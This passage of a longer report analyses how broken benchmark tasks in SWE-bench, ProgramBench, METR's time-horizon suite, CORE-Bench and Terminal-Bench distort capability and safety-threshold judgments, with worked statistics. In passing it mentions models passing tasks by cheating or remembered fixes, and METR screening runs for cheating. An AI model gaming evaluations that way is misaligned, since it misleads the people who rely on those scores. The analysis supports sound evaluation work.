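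The audit implies that at least 82 of the suite's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed, assuming the engineers were right about all 82. The true share is higher if any of the 362 unexamined tasks are broken, as a few may well be. o3 could have solved a broken task by guessing what a strict test required or by remembering the original fix. Epoch earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%, and it now marks the suite as flawed.

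Even so, models can pass tasks that have serious flaws. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not explicitly call for, but the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's release notes. A model that was equally good at programming but lacked this information could have failed.

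The filter could be overcautious and still miss at least 82 flawed tasks because the developers who judged the tasks in 2024 did not necessarily know the projects they came from. A description can also seem complete until someone writes a correct solution that the tests reject. By 2026, OpenAI had 64 attempts at each task, which showed where tests might be rejecting correct solutions.

The remaining defects could affect a safety judgment. To check whether Claude Opus 4.5 could handle a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours, Anthropic used the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified estimated to take more than an hour. Its threshold was an average pass rate above 50% over ten trials. The model solved 21 of the 45, or 47%, which Anthropic described as just below the threshold.

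If four of the tasks that the model failed were unsolvable, it would have solved 21 of 41 sound tasks, which is more than half. At the 16.4% minimum for the whole suite, about seven of the 45 tasks would be flawed, although the rate among long tasks could be different. Remembered solutions could also have raised the score, so it is unclear whether the model's true score is above the threshold. Little depended on this result, because Anthropic based its main finding, that the model could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, on other tests and a survey of its staff.

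### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer suite with longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks that might be broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In the agent review, AI agents searched each project's code, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. Access to the code helps because the rest of the project may make clear a detail that the instructions leave out. After agents had investigated each task several times, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision.

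Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis. OpenAI sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review.

The agent review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the suite, and the engineers identified 249, or 34.1%. Because the filter had covered the whole suite, these are estimates for all 731 tasks, unlike the 59.4% from February. They could still be too low, because neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so they could have found at most 39% of the suite to be broken.

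OpenAI sorted the problems into four main types. The first two, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, had also appeared in the earlier audits. The third was misleading prompts, which pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradicted the tests. The fourth, low-coverage tests, has the opposite effect from the others, because these tests check too little of the requested feature and can pass an incomplete solution.

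The 30% estimate therefore mixes defects that hide ability with defects that exaggerate it. Low coverage was the problem the engineers cited most often for 9.4% of the suite, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Without those tasks, the totals are 24.7% for the engineers and 23.3% for the agents. Although the overall totals differ by almost seven points, both reviews found defects that can cause false failures in about a quarter of the suite. This is only an approximation, because the engineers often found several defects in the same task.

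The engineers and the agent review agreed less about individual tasks, with the engineers' labels overlapping with the review's categories in 74% of cases. OpenAI also reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. This is hard to reconcile with the 37 of the 286 tasks that the engineers did not count as broken, unless OpenAI was referring only to the 200 tasks from the agent review or used a stricter rule for the engineers' total. Experienced reviewers can reasonably differ about how much a competent programmer should be able to infer, and therefore about whether a missing detail makes a task unfair.

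If 30% of the tasks were unsolvable, no model could pass more than 70% of them. The best pass rate is 80.3%, so models must be passing some of the broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, good guesses or memory.

OpenAI attributes the repeated problems to how such suites are built. Programmers write issues and pull requests for colleagues, who can ask questions. They write the tests to check one particular change, not to accept every correct solution. OpenAI now recommends tasks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluating models.

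### Is ProgramBench impossible?

Another way to avoid tests tied to one implementation is to check only what the finished program does. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It gives a model a working program, such as the database SQLite, and its documentation. The model can run the program but can't read its code or use the internet, and it has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It can choose any programming language and function names, so the problem with get_annotation can't arise.

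An AI agent with access to the original source code wrote most of the hidden tests. The median task has 770 tests, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. None of the nine models in the paper solved any of the 200 tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of these failures are unfair. Because the agent that writes the tests can read the source code, it may test features that the model couldn't reasonably discover. The post gives the example of seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. The hidden tests for seqtk use two commands, one of them called kfreq, that don't appear in the documentation the model receives.

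Yang and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection in their paper. They argue that the tasks are "solvable by construction", because the model can run the original program on any test's input and see the correct output. They also report checking all 200 tasks and finding no tests that used undocumented commands or options. If the post is right about seqtk, their check missed at least one task.

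Much of the dispute is about what "solvable" means. A model could in principle discover an undocumented command by trying every possible name, which for a name of five lower-case letters would take up to about 12 million attempts. The post concedes that a hidden feature would not make a task literally impossible, only extremely hard in a way that has little to do with intelligence. That is enough to undermine a claim about what a model can't do, because a model that reproduces every documented feature of seqtk still fails the task, and its failure is almost no evidence about whether it can build software.

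Yang and colleagues decided not to judge which behaviours are reasonable to test. They found the line between meaningful behaviour and incidental implementation detail too subjective, since the eighth decimal place may be irrelevant in one program and essential in another. Their decision makes the tests consistent, but a task can then meet their definition of solvable while requiring something that no sensible programmer would look for.

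Because scoring is all-or-nothing, even rare defects matter. If one test in 1,000 were unfair and the unfair tests were scattered at random, a task with 770 tests would have a 54% chance of containing at least one. In practice, unfair tests probably cluster in a few programs, as they seem to in seqtk, which would leave more tasks unaffected. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests giving important tests more weight, so that one obscure feature can't decide the result.

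A commenter on the post raised the concern that one task's suite ignores 79 tests, about 10% of the total, because the original program fails them. This is weaker evidence of a defect, because keeping those tests would have made the task unsolvable, but it does show that the agent writing the tests makes mistakes. Running the original program can catch a test with the wrong expected output, but not a test of an undocumented command, because the original program passes it.

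About a week after the release, GPT-5.5 solved a first task by rebuilding cmatrix, a program that draws an animation in the terminal. In the interview with Snorkel AI, Yang said people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it appeared. He welcomed the scepticism and accepted that his team would get some things wrong. Solving cmatrix refutes the claim that the whole suite is impossible, but it is one of the easiest tasks and doesn't answer the objection about seqtk.

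Having people attempt the other tasks could help settle which ones are fair, but Yang and colleagues did not do this. They estimate that an average task might take a person or team days, weeks or even months.

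## Defects in long autonomous tasks and research-automation tests

The best-known measure of how much work an AI model can do alone is the time horizon, reported in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous autonomy in AI models, hires skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that METR predicts the model will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

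The current suite has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Another 66 are very short tasks, and five come from RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering.

### How pass rates become a time horizon

A model typically attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. It is equivalent to this formula:

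p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model should pass 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

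A false failure can change both h and β, so its effect depends on the length of the task. The table gives an invented example with equal numbers of tasks at three lengths. In each of the last two rows, defects lower the pass rate at one length by ten percentage points.

| Case | 15-minute tasks | One-hour tasks | Four-hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defects | 80% | 50% | 20% | 60 min | 15 min |
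| Half the four-hour tasks unsolvable | 80% | 50% | 10% | 51 min | 17 min |
| One in eight 15-minute tasks unsolvable | 70% | 50% | 20% | 49 min | 9 min |

False failures on long tasks make the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and slightly raises the 80% horizon. False failures on short tasks make the curve flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon the most.

False failures on short tasks can even raise a very strong model's 50% horizon. METR tested something close to this in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured horizon, at 12 hours. An analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell to nine hours even though it had performed strictly better, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

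This happens because the curve predicts almost certain success on easy tasks. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts about ten times as heavily against the fit as a failure where it predicts 50%. Such failures flatten the curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at that end. Among the models METR tested, only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop. METR did not attribute its short-task failures to defects, but failures caused by defects would affect the curve in the same way.

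When a suite has few long tasks, failures on them can have a large effect on the results. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks that take people two to four hours, most of which were capture-the-flag challenges. These failures pulled the model's success curve below the confidence intervals for its success on tasks of half an hour to two hours. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model in hacking, but the curve would have been the same if the six tasks had been broken.

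METR's confidence intervals would not reveal a general problem with broken tasks. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts. If 5% of the suite is broken, the samples will contain about 5% broken tasks on average, so the whole interval shifts along with the estimate.

Broken tasks cause the most trouble at very high success rates. In notes on the method's limitations, a researcher who co-wrote the original METR study explains that if broken or unfair tasks capped scores at 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be zero, because even the best model could not reach a 99% pass rate at any task length. METR's present formula would still produce a number above zero, because its curve always approaches 100% on short enough tasks, but that number would be an extrapolation from the curve's shape. The researcher estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly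 would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them mislabelled. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly for this reason.

### The revision of January 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new estimate of how long the task takes a human, and 13 both.

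The changes and removals generally addressed confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could easily pass without doing the intended work. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40, so it may have found defects in as many as 55, or 32%. The share that could cause false failures is probably lower, because a task that is easy to cheat on inflates scores instead. METR did not publish a count for each kind of defect.

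METR re-estimated the horizons of several models on the new suite, and some changed a great deal.

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

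GPT-5's rise may not reflect ability that broken tasks had been hiding, because METR also added new tasks, revised human times and moved to a different harness when it repaired the old tasks. Chance could also explain much of the rise, since GPT-5's new estimate is inside its old confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes. The change for the November 2023 GPT-4 is more clearly real, since its new estimate is just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

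METR ran three models on both task suites with both harnesses, Vivaria and Inspect, so readers can separate the effect of the tasks from that of the harness.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | New suite, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6 min | 6.0 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 56 min | 59 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 116 min | 78 min | 119 min |

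With the harness held constant, the new suite raised o3's horizon by 23% or 53%, barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and lowered GPT-4o's by 35% or 17%. Repairing false failures should not lower the horizon of a weak model like GPT-4o, so something else must have outweighed any gain from the repairs. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. New tasks make up almost a third of the suite, and the number of tasks in the suite estimated to take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

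To isolate the effect of the repairs, METR would have to run one model on the old and new versions of the 40 redefined tasks, using the same harness and human times. Its announcement includes no such comparison, so the revision shows that METR found a substantial number of faulty tasks, but not how much they had lowered any model's horizon.

The revision also shortened the doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, because estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, unrelated to the tasks, that had made all the curves too flat and the strongest models look more capable than they were. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

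### The scoring bug in HCAST

In late 2025, METR found another fault, a bug in HCAST's scoring. Kirgis and colleagues list it among cases where grading hid a model's ability and, citing a 2025 METR post on X, report that it led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. They do not specify whether "performance" means the time horizon or the share of tasks passed.

If the figure means 16 percent of the time horizon, the error on a two-hour horizon would be about 20 minutes, which is small compared with METR's interval of 59 to 252 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 on the old suite. If it means 16 percentage points of pass rate, the error would be much larger.

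METR first put Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 113 minutes, and its January 2026 table of old-suite estimates lists 122 minutes, 8% more. Over the same period, the estimates for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 rose by 8% and 10%, while those for o3 and GPT-5 rose by only 1–2%. That pattern would fit a bug that mainly affected Claude models, but none of the increases is 16%. The 16% figure is best treated as evidence that a scoring bug existed and mattered, not as a correction to apply to any particular score.

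Part of METR's routine could catch such bugs. Before a full evaluation, its staff run the model on a small set of development tasks and adjust the set-up to remove spurious failures. During the full evaluation, they sometimes have to fix tasks and restart. Afterwards, they look for runs that may have passed by cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR finalizes the scores. METR also checks that the model had enough tokens, but it describes no equally systematic review of failed runs to see whether any contained correct work.

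### Long tasks without a timed human run

METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the models. A tester passing a task shows that the instructions are sufficient, the environment works, and the checker accepts at least one solution by someone who did not write the task. Human testing is therefore a better check of a task than running the reference solution.

This evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the new suite have measured human times, compared with six of 14 in the old suite, so the share with a timed human success fell from 43% to 16%. For the others, METR uses either an estimate, usually from a researcher who may consult an expert, or the time someone took in a quality-assurance test.

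An estimate of 12 hours is an informed person's judgment of about how long the task would take if everything worked. It can place the task on the horizontal axis of METR's graph, but it does not show that anyone has completed every step, that the files are complete, or that the checker would accept the result. A completed quality-assurance run does show that the task can be passed, though a tester who knows how the task is supposed to work may miss a gap in the instructions.

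A task may lack a human completion time because nobody tried it or because everyone who tried failed. The second is more worrying, but METR estimates the task's length in both cases. It also excludes failed attempts from its measured times, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that participants in the original study could fail by running out of time after eight hours. Such a failure doesn't indicate a defect, but it leaves a long task without a successful run that would have shown it to be sound.

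As with AISI's cyber ranges, a model can supply the missing proof that a task works by passing it without cheating. METR reported in January that the latest models could already do most of the tasks in the new suite, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the suite nearly saturated. Many long tasks have therefore probably been shown to work by now, but only after weaker models had failed them. The proof is still missing for the tasks that would distinguish the strongest models. METR now labels any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

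Defects could more easily go unnoticed in tests of earlier models. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed could include both hard tasks and broken ones.

Relying on estimates of task length can also make a model look too capable. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for 80% of individual human attempts. The highest estimates are likely to be overestimates, so a model that passes those tasks gets too much credit. One correction for this would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

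### Answer intervals in CORE-Bench

Having people complete a task first does not guarantee fair grading either. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper. Its creators ran every task three times by hand, but its grading still rejected correct answers. In the hardest version, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the model gets the paper's code and has to install the software it needs, run the code and answer questions about the output.

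Repeated runs of scientific code often give slightly different numbers, so the creators used their three runs to calculate a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. With three runs, the usual formula gives an interval that extends about five standard deviations either side of the average. If the runs give 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, an answer passes if it is between about 0.87 and 0.97. But if all three give exactly 0.92, the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so a model fails if its computer rounds the last digits differently.

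Kirgis and colleagues attribute a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy to these strict intervals. The figure comes from *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post on X of 3 December 2025 by Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who works on the benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, who had run the model with a different scaffold, had told Kapoor's team about several grading problems. After three days of checking, the team raised the score from 78% to 95%.

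The 17% is therefore a difference of 17 percentage points, or an increase of about 23% over the original score. Strict intervals account for only part of it. Some tasks were so vague that the checker rejected valid interpretations, and one, which the team removed, was impossible because it needed a dataset from a dead web address. Kapoor counts eight tasks with grading problems in addition to the impossible one, but does not say how many of the eight involved strict intervals.

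The number of failures changed more dramatically than the score. The percentages on the leaderboard imply 45 tasks, of which Opus 4.5 at first passed 35 and failed ten. The corrected score of 95.5% corresponds to 42 passes out of 44. Eight of the ten recorded failures thus disappeared. (Adding all eight regraded tasks to the 35 would give 43 passes, so the model had probably already passed one of them, or else the checker had somehow passed it on the task that the team later removed.)

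As in the hacking suites, the scaffold affected scores more than the defects did. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. That 36-point gain was about twice the gain from correcting the grading. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code than with the team's scaffold, so the better scaffold depended on the model.

Kapoor explains that the errors were much harder to see when the best models scored about 20%. Stronger models reached correct answers in ways the creators had not expected, and the checker rejected those answers. A defect like this starts to make a test underestimate ability just as models become good enough for the result to matter.

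The corrected score is not directly comparable with the others on the leaderboard. The team regraded Opus 4.5's answers by hand, but the leaderboard shows no such correction for any other model, so some of those models' correct answers may still be marked wrong. If the team regraded only the answers that the checker had rejected, the regrading could only raise the score, because it would miss any wrong answers that had passed.

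### Other research-automation tests

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce existing results. RE-Bench is closer to new research because it measures how much a model improves on a starting solution to an engineering problem, for instance by making a program faster. To include such a task in a time-horizon estimate, METR has to choose a minimum score for passing. If it sets the minimum too high, useful research work counts as a failure.

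Only five of METR's tasks come from RE-Bench, but they can have a large effect on its time horizon estimates. When METR recalculated its horizons without the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, including all five from RE-Bench, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. METR attributed almost all of the drop to RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. On a task about training a small chat model, Opus 4.5 had never passed and Opus 4.6 passed every time, so the minimum score was achievable. If a defect had made these tasks impossible to pass, Opus 4.6's measured horizon could have been several hours shorter.

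OpenAI's MLE-bench consists of 75 old contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The checker compares the model's predictions with hidden answers and awards a medal if the score would have earned one in the original contest. Kaggle often keeps the original test data private, so OpenAI made new test sets for many of the contests. If a new set is harder than the original, a model could miss a medal that the same work would have won in the original contest. Good predictions can also score nothing if the file is in the wrong format.

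PaperBench, also from OpenAI, requires the model to replicate a recent machine-learning paper by writing the code and running the experiments from scratch. A language model grades the work against a long rubric that OpenAI developed with the paper's authors. Because the rubric gives partial credit, a single faulty requirement is less likely to decide the result. Correct work can still lose marks if it uses a method the rubric does not anticipate, the grading model misreads it, or the code fails to run on the grader's machine.

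Outsiders are least able to find defects in the research tasks that AI companies build for internal use, because the companies usually publish scores without the tasks or checkers. About 85% of METR's suite is also private, which helps keep the answers out of training data. But Carlini found the errors in CORE-Bench only because he could run its tasks and see which answers it rejected.

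## How much a share of broken tasks can hide

Even when a company keeps its tasks private, outsiders can work out how far broken tasks could have lowered a published score. They need to estimate what share of the tasks are broken and how often the model passes those tasks anyway.

### From defects to the score

The observed score is a weighted average:

S = (1 − b)p + bq

Here S is the score, b is the share of broken tasks in the suite, p is the model's success rate on the sound tasks, and q is its pass rate on the broken ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) averages over tasks of different difficulty in the same way. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, it succeeds 35% of the time overall.

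If every broken task is unsolvable, q is zero and the score is (1 − b)p. Suppose a model solves 60% of sound tasks (p) and 30% of the suite is unsolvable (b). The model scores 0.7 × 60% = 42%. If a developer's threshold is 50%, the model scores below it despite solving 60% of sound tasks. Any b above 1/6 would put the score below the threshold, because five-sixths of 60% is 50%. The 60% and 30% are illustrative, though OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken.

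More generally, unsolvable tasks hide that a model has crossed a threshold T when b is greater than 1 − T/p. If T is 50%, a broken share of just over 9% is enough to hide this for a model that solves 55% of sound tasks, but a model that solves 90% would need a broken share of more than 44%. Unsolvable tasks are therefore most likely to hide the crossing when a model is only slightly above the threshold.

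A tester who knows b can recover p by dividing the score by 1 − b. Usually b is uncertain, so the corrected score is too. If b could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, a score of 42% implies a success rate on sound tasks of between 47% and 60%, so the tester can't tell whether the model has crossed the 50% threshold.

When q is above zero, defects lower the score by b(p − q), which can be much less than b. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a suite of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) describes the repair of 28 of them, or 31%. Its task-by-task results imply that the average pass rate on those 28 tasks rose from about 35% to 48%, which raised the score on the whole suite by only about four percentage points. If the agents had failed all 28 tasks before the repair and passed 48% afterward, the score would have risen by about 15 points.

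The gain also varied between agents. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, and the two weakest agents scored lower after the repair. Some repairs had made tasks stricter, and Buchanan and colleagues note that making a hard task solvable does little for an agent that rarely solves hard tasks. The formula also implies that stronger models lose more points to broken tasks, because the score is too low by b × p when q is zero. Unsolvable tasks also shrink the gap between models. If 30% of the suite is unsolvable, two models that are 20 points apart on sound tasks will be 14 points apart on the whole suite.

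Running each task more often gives a more precise estimate of S, but S is still below p. Milletarì and Kundu divide the uncertainty in a score into variation between attempts at the same task and variation between tasks, and extra attempts reduce only the first. For 40 tasks drawn from their example, their formula gives a standard error of about 7.5 points with one attempt per task, and 4.1 points even with unlimited attempts. Neither figure includes the effect of defects.

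### Defects among the hardest tasks

The average share of broken tasks can be misleading, because a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability usually depends on the hardest tasks. A model that solves beginners' puzzles may still be unable to break into a well-defended network, so testers check whether it can solve the puzzles most similar to such an attack.

Suppose 10 tasks in a suite of 100 are unsolvable. The highest possible score is then 90%. If all 10 are among the 20 hardest tasks, no model can score above 50% on those 20. The table uses a hypothetical model that solves 90% of the solvable easier tasks and 60% of the solvable hard ones.

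| Case | 80 easier tasks | 20 hardest tasks | Whole suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defects | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| 10 unsolvable tasks, spread evenly | 81% | 54% | 76% |
| 10 unsolvable tasks, all among the hardest | 90% | 30% | 78% |

When the defects are all among the hardest tasks, the model's score on those tasks falls to half its true value. But its score on the whole suite is slightly higher than when the defects are spread evenly, because the model would have failed some of those hard tasks anyway. A reader who saw only the overall score could not detect the larger error on the hard tasks.

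Some evidence suggests that real defects cluster this way. Of the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues class 19 as hard, seven as medium and two as easy. However, sorting the tasks by their pass rates before the repair gives the same counts. If the labels were based on those pass rates, the evidence is partly circular, because a defect lowers a task's pass rate and so makes the task look hard. After the repair, agents still failed 14 of the 28 at least half the time, so many of the tasks do seem to be hard. To show that hard tasks have more defects, one would also need to know how many of the other 61 tasks are hard.

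The clustering is clearer among tasks that no model has solved. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 639 tasks from the development of the next version of the suite, and 125 of them had no honest pass. For 14 of the 125, the task author's own solution failed, and for another eight, infrastructure caused at least half of the failed attempts. Those 22 tasks are 3.4% of the 639 but 18% of the 125. They may not all be impossible, but there is little reason to treat failure on them as evidence of inability.

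This happens in any suite, because a model's failures include all the unsolvable tasks but only some of the sound ones. If q is zero, the share of failures that come from unsolvable tasks is

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − p)).

Suppose 10% of the tasks in a suite are unsolvable. These tasks account for about 12% of the failures of a model that solves 20% of the sound tasks, and about 53% for a model that solves 90% of them. As models improve, broken tasks make up a growing share of the failures that a developer could cite as evidence of a remaining limit, even if the suite stays the same.

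Token limits also affect the hardest tasks most. AISI points out that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts those tasks off first. None of the models it tested could finish "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### What zero successes can rule out

The formula cannot correct a score of zero, because dividing zero by 1 − b still gives zero. Testers can instead calculate the highest true success rate at which a run of failures would not be too unlikely.

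If a model's true success rate on sound tasks is p, it fails n independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true success rate of 10%, for instance, the chance of failing all 40 tasks in a suite is about 1.5%. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Sound tasks, all failed | 95% upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|
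| 40 | 7.2% |
| 28 | 10.1% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 2 | 78% |

For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same problem arises in medicine when no patient in a trial suffers a complication. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the seminal discussion of why seeing no such events does not show that the risk is zero.

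Only sound tasks count towards n. If 30% of a 40-task suite is unsolvable, 28 tasks remain and the bound rises modestly, from 7.2% to 10.1%. If only five tasks resemble the feared attack and three of them are unsolvable, the bound rises much more, from 45% to 78%. For binary exploitation in InterCode-CTF, only one of the four tasks was usable, so the bound rises from 53% to 95%.

Even a bound of 7.2% may be too high to support a claim that a model lacks a capability. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a cryptography challenge that a model solved in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so an attacker could expect to pay about $224 per success. Irregular argues that such a challenge is practically solved for attackers who can keep trying against many targets. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a 1% rate of harmful responses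 with 95% confidence takes 299 responses, all harmless. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a 1% success rate would take failures on 299 sound tasks, far more than most cyber suites contain.

The bound applies to the average across tasks. An average of 7% could mean that the model has a small chance of solving each task, or that it can reliably solve 7% of the kinds of task the suite represents. The second case could be more dangerous if an attacker can choose the target.

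The calculation also assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from the set of tasks that testers care about. Milletarì and Kundu call this "a modeling assumption, not a guarantee", and point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Suppose the 40 tasks are eight groups of five near-copies, and a model that fails one task in a group fails all five. The test then gives only eight independent results, and the bound rises from 7.2% to 31%.

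Published results of zero often don't include enough detail for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, whereas Anthropic counted challenges, with up to 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of five to 30 attempts succeeded. A reader who used the number of attempts as n in one case and the number of tasks in another would get bounds on different quantities.

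Repeated attempts at one task do support a narrower bound, on the model's success rate at that task. *REIN* (2026), a method for training language models to abstain from questions they are likely to get wrong, uses the same formula for repeated answers to a single question. If all 16 answers are wrong, the chance of a correct answer is at most 13.4%, with 90% confidence. But if the answer key is wrong, the bound applies only to how often the checker accepts the model's answers, which could all be correct.

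### Repeated failures and shared defects

Testers rarely know which tasks are sound, but they can estimate the chance that a task is broken and use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly a failure suggests that the model is incapable. In this hypothetical example, the model is equally likely to be capable or incapable before the test. As in the earlier example, a capable model solves a sound task 90% of the time and an incapable one never does, but the task now has a 30% chance of being unsolvable.

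A capable model fails if the task is unsolvable (a 30% chance) or if the task is sound but the model fails anyway (0.7 × 0.1 = 7%), so its total chance of failing is 37%. An incapable model always fails. If a model is equally likely to be capable or incapable before the test, the chance that it is capable after failing once is 0.37 / (0.37 + 1), or 27%.

| Result | Chance of this result from a capable model | Chance that the model is capable |
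|---|---|---|
| One failure, task known to be sound | 10% | 9% |
| One failure, task may be unsolvable | 37% | 27% |
| Ten failures on the same task | 30% | 23% |
| Three failed tasks with independent defects | 5% | 5% |
| Three failed tasks that share any defect | 30% | 23% |

Ten failures on one task provide little more evidence than the first failure alone, because of the 1/b limit given earlier. A tester who wrongly treated the ten attempts as independent would raise 0.37 to the tenth power and conclude that the model had about a one in 20,000 chance of being capable.

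Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found a real example in the task pipeline-tied-weights. All 18 ordinary attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantive work, so the later attempts provided no more evidence about the agents' ability than the first.

Trying different tasks is more informative only if their defects are independent. If three tasks depend on the same faulty grading code, failing all three is no stronger evidence than failing one of them three times. When Buchanan and colleagues applied their audit method to part of another suite, Harbor-Index, a manual review found two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks. One bug made the checker run the agent's program twice, and the other mishandled special characters.

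Most suites probably have a mixture of shared and separate defects. Suppose each task still has a 30% chance of being unsolvable, but half of that chance comes from a fault that would affect every task. After the model fails three tasks, the chance that it is capable is 14%. Running more tasks with the same harness can't bring that below 13%. To lower it further, testers would have to check the shared code or use a suite with a different harness.

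A 30% chance that a task is unsolvable is high for a typical task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that the creators of ScienceAgentBench, a suite of 102 science tasks, confirmed 12 defects, only some of which made a task unsolvable. In Terminal-Bench, only three of the 28 repaired tasks had a pass rate of zero before the repair. If the chance that the task is unsolvable were 10%, ten failures would leave a 9% chance that the model is capable. However, a suite's average share of unsolvable tasks is too low an estimate for a task that several strong models have failed, because those failures are evidence of a defect.

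The result also depends on the starting odds. If earlier results had suggested an 80% chance that the model was capable, ten failures on a task with a 30% chance of being unsolvable would still leave a 55% chance that it was. The even odds in the table might suit a model about which little is known, but they are probably too low for the successor to a model that almost crossed the threshold.

Inspecting a task can give better evidence of a model's inability than repeating it. Suppose an inspection cuts the chance that the task is unsolvable from 30% to 3%. A single failure then leaves an 11% chance that the model is capable, which is lower than the chance left by ten failures on the uninspected task.

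### Long chains of steps

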